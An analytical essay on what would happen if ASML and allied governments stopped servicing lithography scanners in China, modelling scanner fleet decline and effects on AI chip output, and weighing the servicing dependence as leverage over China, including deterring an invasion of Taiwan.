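If 100 scanners fail at a rate of 8% a month, with no local repair and no reuse of parts from scrapped scanners, 38 will still be working after a year (100 × e^(−0.08 × 12) = 100 × e^(−0.96)). If parts from each scrapped scanner can repair three others, the exponent is a quarter as large and 79 will still be working. A stock of parts that covers every failure in the first six months delays the decline by six months.

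| Scanners still working, out of 100 | No cannibalisation (k = 0) | Three repairs per scrapped scanner (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 months, no parts stock | 38 | 79 |
| After 12 months, six-month stock | 62 | 89 |
| After 24 months, no parts stock | 15 | 62 |
| After 24 months, six-month stock | 24 | 70 |
| After 24 months, no stock, half of failures fixed locally | 38 | 79 |

These numbers are illustrative. The 8% failure rate means an average scanner needs a part from the vendor about once a year, which is plausible, but no published data supports it.

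Cannibalisation makes more difference here than the stock of parts. The stock gives the fab six months, while raising k from 0 to 3 extends the time until half the scanners are out of service from about 9 months to about 35.

For the one-year estimate to hold in this model, with fewer than 5 scanners in 100 surviving a year, about 25% would have to fail each month if there were no cannibalisation or local repair. With k = 3, the rate would have to be about 100%, or one failure per scanner per month. The scanners' 95% availability makes that rate seem very unlikely but doesn't quite rule it out, because a scanner that stopped once a month for a day and a half would still be available 95% of the time, and ASML delivers most parts within a day.

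#### What nobody outside the industry knows

Neither λ nor the size of the fabs' parts stocks is public. Much of the fleet is new, which helps the fabs. McGuire reports that China bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The stages and electronics in a new scanner have less wear, but a heavily used laser module wears out as fast in a new scanner as in an old one.

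Nobody can be sure of r until a cut-off happens. Older scanners have reportedly been upgraded with second-hand components, which suggests r is above zero. It would probably rise as local engineers learned and Chinese suppliers copied more parts. But CNAS points out that China has a limited number of highly skilled lithography engineers, so the ones who keep old scanners running can't also develop new ones.

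The value of k could be well above three for control boards but is close to zero for laser modules. It is exactly zero for a calibration that only ASML's staff can do, because a scrapped scanner can't replace their expertise.

The model's smooth curve is also misleading for parts that wear out. If most scanners received new laser modules at about the same time, few modules would fail in the first months and many would fail together later. A fab might seem to have adapted to the cut-off shortly before losing much of its scanner capacity.

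#### Scanners that run but print badly

The model counts a scanner as working even if it ruins half its wafers. According to an article about EUV in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, yield, throughput or reliability can fall rapidly when a machine drifts outside its tolerances. Immersion scanners are simpler than EUV machines, but multiple patterning leaves them little room for error.

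A fab's output of good chips depends on the number of working scanners multiplied by the yield. Suppose 79 of 100 scanners survive the first year, but poor calibration halves the yield from 50% to 25%. The fab then makes about 40% as many good chips as before (0.79 × 0.5). That is almost as bad as losing 62 scanners with no change in yield, but counting only the working scanners would put the loss at 21%.

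SMIC also has little spare capacity to absorb such losses. It used 93.7% of its capacity across all lines, old and new, in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). If the scanners are as busy as the rest, losses in the modelled fleet would use up the spare capacity in about one month without cannibalisation, or three months with it.

### From scanners to AI chips

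China's production of AI chips depends on immersion scanners for both processors and memory. Every chip that companies like Huawei make, and all the high-bandwidth memory (stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor), comes from ASML's immersion machines, Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told Congress. This is true of what China makes at home, but Huawei has also used chips from abroad. It reportedly shipped about 800,000 Ascend AI processors in 2025, and the American Enterprise Institute says most of them used a stock of silicon that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. As that stock runs out, Huawei depends more on SMIC's scanners. Its target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and some AI processors combine two.)

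The most detailed recent figures on SMIC's capacity come from a weak source, *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 column on the Chinese business site TMTPOST. According to the column, SMIC aims to reach 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 on N+2, its main 7-nanometre-class process. By its estimate, this would provide about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for 4.2 million. It puts yield at just over 50% in 2025.

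The column's figures don't fit together well. It puts Huawei's share at 15,000 wafers a month, or 43% of capacity, which implies a total of 35,000 rather than 70,000. Perhaps 35,000 is closer to SMIC's current capacity and 70,000 is the target.

The number of AI chips also looks low for so many wafers. A wafer holds about 80 large AI dies of 650 square millimetres, or about 40 good ones at a 50% yield. A line making 70,000 wafers a month could therefore produce more than 33 million good dies a year, but 2.6 million AI chips would need only 5.2 million, even with two dies each. Either phone processors and other products take most of the wafers, or the real capacity or yield is much lower than the column's figures.

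#### How many scanners AI chips need

The American Enterprise Institute calculates that a typical immersion scanner running nonstop could make at most 2.4 million passes over wafers in a year. It also says that a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps and that a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each. That comes to roughly 100 passes per wafer. At half the maximum rate, a scanner can process 12,000 wafers a year, or 1,000 a month, assuming immersion scanners make every pass.

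| What SMIC makes | Wafers a month | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million AI dies a year at 50% yield | 3,300 | 3–4 |
| 1.6 million AI dies a year at 20% yield | 8,300 | 8–9 |
| Everything on N+2, if capacity is 35,000 | 35,000 | 35 |
| Everything on N+2, if capacity is 70,000 | 70,000 | 70 |

The 20% yield is the low end of what the American Enterprise Institute reports for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, so it is pessimistic for 7-nanometre chips. A real fab would also need spare scanners and couldn't divide the work so neatly. Even so, AI processors seem to need a small part of a national fleet of about 350 scanners. The whole N+2 line would need only 10–20% of that fleet.

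This is hard to reconcile with the reported shortage. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. The shortage may come from poor yield, a lack of the best scanners, or limits on other machines that N+2 needs. A count of scanners would not show any of these.

AI processors also need memory. Making 800,000 processors a year, each with eight stacks of eight memory dies, would take about 51 million DRAM dies. If CXMT gets 360 good dies from each wafer, it would have to make about 12,000 wafers a month. That is more wafers than the processors themselves need in the table above, though each DRAM wafer needs fewer passes. A cut-off that spared SMIC but stopped CXMT would still hold back AI production unless China could import the memory or had stockpiled it.

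### Giving AI chips priority

If AI chips need only a small part of the fleet, the Chinese government could protect their production by letting other production fall. In the model's worst case, with no stock, local repair or cannibalisation, 134 of 350 scanners would still be working after a year. That is nearly twice as many as the whole N+2 line needs even at 70,000 wafers a month. The fleet would take about 20 months to shrink to 70 scanners, and 29 months to shrink to 35.

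AI chips could take over capacity now used for many other chips. SMIC makes the Kirin 9030, a processor for Huawei's flagship phones, on N+3, another of its 7-nanometre-class processes, according to Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*. Huawei could make fewer phone chips and use the scanners for its Ascend AI chips. Fabs that make chips for cars and household appliances could give up laser modules, sensors and whole scanners for AI chip production. AI chip output might then rise during the first year of a cut-off while total chip output fell.

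The political means to do this seem to exist already. TMTPOST describes SMIC's N+2 capacity as rationed by national priority, state shareholders and local governments, with Huawei first in line under a five-year contract. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the company had changed how it allocates capacity because Chinese demand was growing faster, according to the state media report *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). SMIC made that change for commercial reasons, but it would use much the same process to carry out a political decision.

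Moving wafers is easier than moving scanners. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported in 2024 that a bridge connects the cleanrooms of two SMIC buildings, so wafers can pass between them and the two work as one fab. If a scanner on a line making AI chips stopped working, the wafers could cross the bridge to a working scanner. A scanner in another city would be much less useful, because the chipmaker would have to dismantle, transport and recalibrate it without ASML's help.

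Priority would also make parts last longer. Suppose a laser module lasts 12 months in constant use and the average one has six months left when the cut-off begins. If all 350 scanners keep running, all their modules will have worn out in about a year. If only 70 run, using modules taken from the rest as needed, the same supply lasts 30 months. This assumes that engineers can move modules between different scanner models and get them working again, which may not be possible for every model.

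#### Where priority stops working

AI chips need the scanners with the best alignment, which are scarcer. Tom's Hardware reports that China's most advanced lines rely mainly on dozens of high-end DUV machines. If only 60 of the 350 scanners can print the finest layers, the AI line can lose very few of them before output falls. The other 290 could still print less demanding layers and supply shared parts, but they couldn't supply a stage or lens found only in the better model.

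A fault that no Chinese engineer can fix would affect AI chip production lines too. If a type of sensor fails and nobody in China can recalibrate its replacement, the government can choose which scanner gets the last working sensor but can't produce another.

AI processor production also depends on more than lithography. Suppose SMIC keeps 90% of its processor output, CXMT keeps 50% of its high-bandwidth memory output and packaging is unaffected. Once China has used up any spare memory, it can complete only about half as many AI processors as before. China would have to prioritise scanners, etching machines and deposition machines in several companies' fabs at once, and the companies may resist giving up parts to each other.

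AI data centres need ordinary chips as well. Zhao listed power-management chips, speciality memory and controller chips among the AI-related products whose demand had grown faster than SMIC expected. SMIC makes many of these on older lines, which the government would strip for parts first. China could import some of these chips, but if it stripped too many older lines, it might not have enough of them to install all its AI processors.

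The economic cost would grow too. Losing half the country's phone processors would hurt Huawei, and a shortage of simple chips could stop car factories. The government might accept these losses in the first year to protect AI. By the third year, carmakers and provincial governments would have had time to object.

### Growth in computing power

Chips that China already has would keep working after a cut-off, because data centres don't depend on ASML to run them. A service ban would therefore slow growth in China's computing power long before it reduced the total. Output of new chips would also take time to fall, because a wafer can take up to six months to become a finished chip and many wafers would already be past their most difficult steps when the ban began.

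Suppose a country has 100 units of AI computing power when the cut-off begins. It is adding 60 a year, and had planned to add 120 in the next year and 240 in the year after. A full service ban stops this expansion, because vendors would no longer install new machines. Using the same 8% failure rate and no stock of parts, and letting AI output fall in line with the fleet, gives these totals:

| Total computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years |
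|---|---|---|
| Service continues and expansion goes to plan | 220 | 460 |
| Expansion stops, existing scanners keep working | 160 | 220 |
| Fleet shrinks, with cannibalisation (k = 3) | 153 | 195 |
| Fleet shrinks, without cannibalisation (k = 0) | 139 | 153 |

The total keeps rising even in the worst case. Most of the loss comes from expansion that doesn't happen, so a government could lose more than half its planned computing power without losing any scanners. Giving AI chips priority would bring the result close to the second row, or above it if SMIC switched phone-chip capacity to AI chips. Getting back to the first row would be much harder.

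This calculation leaves out other sources of computing power. China can import some Nvidia processors and rent computing power abroad. If domestic chips were a small part of China's total computing power, a service ban would reduce that total less than the table suggests.

China's production is also low already, at 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Huawei's best AI chip had about 20% of the processing power of the best American one in late 2025, and McGuire expects that to fall to 4% by the end of 2027, based on the companies' published plans. On these figures, a cut-off would barely change the current gap in output. It would mainly help the United States by preventing China from narrowing the gap later.

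The effect of a cut-off would eventually fade if China could build its own scanners. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, reporting a forecast by the Swiss bank UBS, puts Chinese immersion machines two to five years away. The reported start of production in 2026 suggests the first machines will arrive at the early end of that range, though replacing a fleet would take longer.

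A cut-off would therefore probably limit China's AI computing power most between about one and five years after it began. It would help little if the decisive advances in AI came within the next 12 months, because chipmakers could get through most of that time by using stocks of parts, finishing wafers already in production and giving priority to AI chips. It would matter much more if those advances took three years and depended on who could build the most new data centres.

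## When dependence on servicing gives leverage

A government has leverage if it can change another government's choices by threatening a loss or offering to ease one. Denial, by contrast, removes a capability whatever the other side chooses. If the United States and its allies only want China to make fewer AI chips, they can stop servicing SMIC's machines without asking Beijing for anything. But if they want to stop an invasion of Taiwan or get Beijing to sign an agreement, Chinese leaders have to believe that their decision will determine whether the machines keep running.

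### What makes a threat work

Suppose a government judges a demand purely by its expected losses. It should give in if:

C < (p − q) × L

C is what the government would give up by complying, and L is what it would lose without servicing. The chance of losing servicing is p if the government refuses and q if it complies.

If L is 100, p is 60% and q is 10%, the threat can win any concession the target values at less than 50. If the target comes to think it has a 50% chance of losing servicing even after complying, that limit falls to 10. Under pure denial, p and q are both 100%, so the threat can't win any concession, however much damage the denial does.

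Defense Priorities, a US think tank, rates a deterrent by its severity and credibility, which correspond to L and p. Leverage over servicing also depends on q, and needs five conditions:

- The loss is large and comes soon enough to affect the decision.
- The target has few substitutes, since each one reduces L.
- The party making the threat controls the servicing.
- That party can bear the cost of carrying out the threat.
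- The target believes that servicing will continue, or resume, if it complies.

### Deterring an invasion of Taiwan

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. They thought the United States could no longer rely on threatening to defeat an invasion, so it should help ensure that China would lose more than it gained from a successful one. A Chinese analyst with naval contacts had told them that China's forces aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond.

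Without TSMC, they argued, China's technology industries would stall in the middle of a war and suffer for years afterwards. In 2020, China made only 6% of the chips it used. To make the threat believable, they suggested a mechanism that a confirmed invasion would trigger automatically, and plans to evacuate the engineers. Their precedent was Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines to deter Nazi Germany. They didn't expect the threat to work alone, so they combined it with sanctions, preparations for guerrilla war, and US assurances that it would not support Taiwanese independence.

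After Bloomberg reported that ASML could shut off EUV machines remotely, *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) called this a cleaner way to achieve the same effect. A shut-off could stop all the machines almost at once, with less risk of an accident. McKinney also thought that involving ASML and the Dutch government made the threat more credible, presumably because they would lose less than Taiwan by carrying it out. He wrote that the Dutch government had practised using the switch, but Bloomberg reported only that the government had simulated an invasion.

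A shut-off has an advantage over most threats because China can avoid the loss by doing nothing. TSMC and ASML have strong commercial reasons to keep the machines running in peacetime, so q, the chance of a shut-off without an invasion, is close to zero. The chance of a shut-off after an invasion, p, is less certain, because someone would have to give the order in time and neither company will confirm that it can disable the machines. If China doesn't know the machines can be disabled, that ability can't deter an invasion, though it could still keep the invader from using them.

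#### Whether Beijing would care

China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, so some critics doubt that chips affect its plans. McKinney replies that Beijing has always had reasons to invade and has held back because it stood to lose more than it would gain. Capturing working fabs would increase the gain. He cites Chen Wenling, an economist and former Chinese government research official who in 2022 called for seizing TSMC, but accepts that such examples don't settle the matter.

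Cliff (2022) raises a more serious problem in *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the McKinney and Harris paper. China already trades with Taiwan almost without restriction, so political union would bring mainly symbolic benefits, and no outsider can calculate how much Beijing would give up for them. Cliff thinks Chinese leaders who feared losing Taiwan for good would accept almost any sacrifice. C would then be far larger than L in the inequality.

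Cliff also agrees with Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who argued in a published reply to the paper that losing chips would add little to the other economic damage of a war. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year. McKinney himself now says that the shut-off strengthens deterrence only "on the margin", which seems about right.

Export controls reduce the effect further because China learns to do without the restricted goods. McKinney points out that the more controls governments impose in peacetime, the smaller the shock to China in a war. US rules already keep most of TSMC's best AI processors from Chinese buyers.

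Disabling TSMC's machines could even suit Beijing. Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, suggests that China might move against Taiwan partly to stop advanced chips from reaching the United States, and the shut-off would also stop them. Lawfare expects political aims to matter more to Beijing, but to the extent that China wants to hold back American AI, a threat to stop TSMC's production would not deter it.

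#### The damage to everyone else

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, said in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion within a year. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and that Flournoy's objection implies the United States would keep buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan.

Many governments might want to do that. If ASML could unlock the machines, an occupier could offer to resume chip exports in return for a restart, and countries short of chips would be tempted to accept, which would give China the leverage. McKinney wants the loss to be permanent because that makes it a stronger deterrent. But a government that wants to bargain needs to be able to undo the loss.

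Withholding parts and engineers is a milder option than destroying the fabs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the United States can keep China from inheriting TSMC without destroying it. McKinney thinks such reassurances almost invite an invasion, since Chinese engineers would probably find workable substitutes in time. He is right that withholding parts is a less certain obstacle than destruction, although engineers who have coped with DUV machines would find EUV much harder.

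The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and argues instead for a chip embargo on China. The objection is stronger against demolishing the fabs than against shutting off the EUV machines, because a shut-off would leave the DUV machines intact. Chips also take months to make, so in a short war Taiwan would depend on chips it already had.

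A threat to disable the machines in an invasion may not cover other ways of gaining control. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese pressure on Taiwan's air and sea traffic cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Buyers with Chinese state credit then offer to buy 51% of the company. Without an invasion, it isn't clear that anyone would disable the machines. Withdrawing service would suit this case better, because Dutch licensing also covers parts for TSMC in Taiwan, and the Dutch government could reconsider those licences if the company changed hands.

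### Bargaining over machines in China

Withdrawing service from Chinese fabs would be a slower threat, since Beijing could protect AI chip production for the first year or so by sacrificing other production. A Chinese leader facing a demand this month might reasonably give less weight to a loss that would come mostly in 2028. China has few substitutes for ASML's scanners, but considerably more for foreign etching and deposition machines.

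The promise to restore service is the weakest part of the threat. The US government tightened its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2024, so Chinese officials may expect to lose servicing eventually whatever they do, which would make q high. They would also use any reprieve to stock up on parts, which would reduce L the next time.

To gain leverage from a threat, a government must also demand something of the country it threatens. The MATCH Act's demands are directed at the Netherlands and Japan, not China. Its sponsors want to reduce what Chinese fabs can make, so the act is mainly meant to deny China that capacity rather than to bargain with it. A government that wanted to bargain could ask for something limited, such as steady supplies of rare earths, in return for continued servicing. It would have little chance of getting China to give up advanced AI, because that would be an enormous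 loss for China.

### Who makes the decision

| Party | What it can do alone | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Withdraw engineers and remote help; perhaps lock EUV machines | Lost sales and customers' distrust |
| Dutch government | Refuse or withdraw licences for controlled parts and software | Chinese retaliation and harm to ASML |
| US government | Stop American companies and parts, including ASML's light sources from San Diego | Damage to its own chip supply and alliances |
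| TSMC | Shut down its own machines, or disconnect them from ASML | Its business depends on them |
| SMIC | Disconnect machines, stock parts and hire ASML's local engineers | ASML might stop helping sooner |

In Taiwan, these parties may disagree about whether the machines should stop at all. Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump chose as the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC intact, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed if China invades Taiwan*. But senior Taiwanese officials condemned talk of the United States bombing TSMC. McKinney blames their reaction partly on a Chinese disinformation campaign that omitted the condition that China invade first. Even so, a Taiwanese government would have good reason to want the final say over its most important company.

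In the Chinese case, the Dutch government objects both to the proposed restrictions and to the United States imposing them. According to Quell, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill's limits went "far, far too far" and that the cabinet was preparing for it to pass. The foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

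Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The News International, *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH ACT chip export controls with Trump*, 2026). In early December he announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). The Netherlands is still willing to work with the United States on chips. In June it joined Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance (Martindale, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, 2026).

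The bill gives the Dutch government a weak incentive to adopt American-style controls, because ASML would lose roughly the same Chinese business under US controls if the government refused. By complying, the government would mainly keep licensing in its own hands and protect ASML from US penalties.

These divisions also weaken any threat to China. If Beijing thinks the Dutch government will keep issuing licences, it has less reason to make concessions to the United States. If the US government agreed to restore servicing in a deal, the Dutch government would still have to approve the licences, and ASML would have to send its engineers back.

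### Retaliation and customers' trust

ASML could survive losing its service business in China, about 4% of its sales, but Chinese retaliation could affect many other companies.

China showed how quickly it could do so in April 2025, when it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Some carmakers ran short of magnets and had to stop production within about two months. In October China announced much broader rules that would have required licences even for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States in turn suspended a rule that extended its Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms.

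China therefore won relief from a US export control by threatening a loss and then offering to ease it. The threat met the conditions for leverage unusually well because the loss would have come quickly, buyers had few other suppliers, and one government controlled the licences. Withdrawing servicing from Chinese fabs would cause harm more slowly and require several governments to agree.

That autumn, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finished in China. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, which suggests that China could do more harm in a larger dispute over ASML.

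China also punishes individual firms. In October 2025 it barred Chinese organisations from dealing with TechInsights, which has taken apart Huawei's processors. In August 2026 it imposed measures on the American firm Compliance Testing for assisting the US telecoms regulator, and on six other US organisations for supporting sanctions over Xinjiang, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026). On the same day China tightened controls on drone exports to the United States.

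ASML could face a more direct conflict of laws. Foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions risk heavy penalties under new Chinese decrees, IO+ reports. If ASML had promised to maintain SMIC's scanners and US law forbade it, the company would have to break either Chinese or US rules.

But Beijing has reason to be careful with ASML itself. Chinese fabs want ASML's scanners and engineers, so driving the company out would achieve part of what the MATCH Act is meant to do. Beijing would more likely punish companies it could replace, or restrict materials that Europe and the United States need. In November 2026 China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if the US government persisted with new limits on remote access to AI chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

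A cut-off would also show buyers in other countries that a vendor might stop servicing machines it had already sold them. They couldn't replace ASML's scanners, but they could stock more parts, disconnect their machines from the vendor and insist on more training for their own technicians. For etching and deposition, they could also choose vendors from a country they trusted more. Each precaution would weaken a later threat to cut them off.

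Remote disabling would probably alarm buyers more than losing maintenance would. Xinhua reports that the Chinese government is already investigating imported printers and copiers whose built-in software foreigners develop, test or maintain, because it thinks they may threaten national security. ASML's lithography scanners contain the same kind of software. There is no sign that the investigation covers them, but if ASML remotely disabled scanners anywhere, China and other buyers would have a reason to demand machines that nobody abroad could stop.

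### A cut-off or adjustable licences

A full cut-off harms China whether or not it cooperates, and China starts adapting at once. Governments can still bargain by offering to restore service, but the offer loses value as local engineers learn to do the repairs and Chinese toolmakers copy the parts.

In an extreme example, the Confederacy held back cotton exports during the American Civil War in the hope that Britain and France would intervene on its side, but they stayed out, and their mills found cotton elsewhere. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) concludes from this that leverage "decays when it triggers adaptation". Scanners are far harder to replace than cotton, so leverage from servicing them would decay more slowly.

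Licences let governments impose part of the loss and hold the rest back. For example, governments could allow routine calibration at an SMIC fab but refuse laser modules, or shorten the licences from a year to three months. If China met a demand, they could approve the modules. That would give China evidence that complying worked, which would lower q.

Governments could also learn how well Chinese fabs cope before risking a full cut-off. If officials refused certain parts to one fab for six months and its output hardly changed, they would know their threat was weaker than they had thought.

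However, any warning gives fabs time to prepare. Suppose a scanner uses one laser module a year and a yearly licence lets its owner import two. After a year of importing the full allowance, the owner has a spare module and can run the scanner for about another year without deliveries. To prevent such stockpiling, the licence would have to limit each fab's imports to the number of modules it uses and require the return of worn modules, which would also help officials count them.

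Licences are also easier than a fixed law to trade away for something unrelated. IO+ reports that Nvidia is allowed to sell some advanced chips to China in exchange for giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds. A president could strike a similar bargain over servicing, which a fixed law prevents. ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which kept American arms sales to Taiwan from becoming a bargaining chip after President Carter ended official recognition. It also quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that being able to refer Chinese negotiators to Congress was "very useful".

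Governments that mainly want to limit Chinese chip production should therefore prefer a firm law, since they want nothing from China in return. Those that do want something from China need officials authorized to ease the pressure. The compromise reported in December, under which vendors could service restricted machines with US permission, would allow either policy.

### Slowing or deterring rival AI projects

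Supporters of service restrictions increasingly justify them by pointing to the race to develop AI. FDD Action, which lobbies for the MATCH Act, calls DUV lithography the "single most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain, according to IO+. According to ChinaTalk, the act is worth supporting if keeping the largest possible lead in chips and AI is critical to national security, but otherwise its limited effect on Chinese chipmaking probably wouldn't justify the strain on alliances.

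These are arguments for denial, so they don't require a believable promise to China. Their strength depends on the size and timing of the loss, which would be small in the first year. "Most controllable" is also a generous description of a supply chain in which the Dutch government issues ASML's licences, Japan has its own vendors and SMIC can hire the local engineers.

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) proposes that the United States put ASML's monopoly on EUV machines at the centre of its plans for deterring war over Taiwan. That would at least use the dependence as leverage, since China could avoid the loss by not attacking. But the proposal is open to Cliff's objection that Beijing may value Taiwan far more than chips.

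A government could also threaten to withhold servicing to make a rival accept limits on AI itself, such as inspections of its largest data centres. A rival that considered AI decisive would be very unlikely to stop a project this year to keep its scanners working two years later, particularly as its existing chips would keep running. It might accept a narrower limit if it was already worried about the same risk. The government would also need to check that the rival had complied, and scanner records don't cover how finished chips are used.

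By some of these measures, American AI projects are more exposed than Chinese ones. They depend on TSMC's EUV machines, which would stop sooner without ASML's parts than China's DUV machines would. IO+ reports that some critics of the Dutch government consider ASML Europe's strongest geopolitical lever. But ASML depends on light sources from San Diego, so a Dutch threat would be hard to believe because the Dutch would do themselves great harm by carrying it out.

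Slowing China's AI projects could also make Taiwan harder to protect. McKinney warns that if China fails to develop substitutes, it may conclude that it can only get ahead in computing by seizing Taiwan's chip industry. Disabling the machines would remove much of what China would gain, so he thinks tighter export controls make a credible shut-off more necessary. But tighter controls also leave China with less to lose from a shut-off. If Lawfare is right about the motive to cut off American supplies, a China that had fallen far behind might be willing to invade even if it expected every EUV machine on the island to stop.
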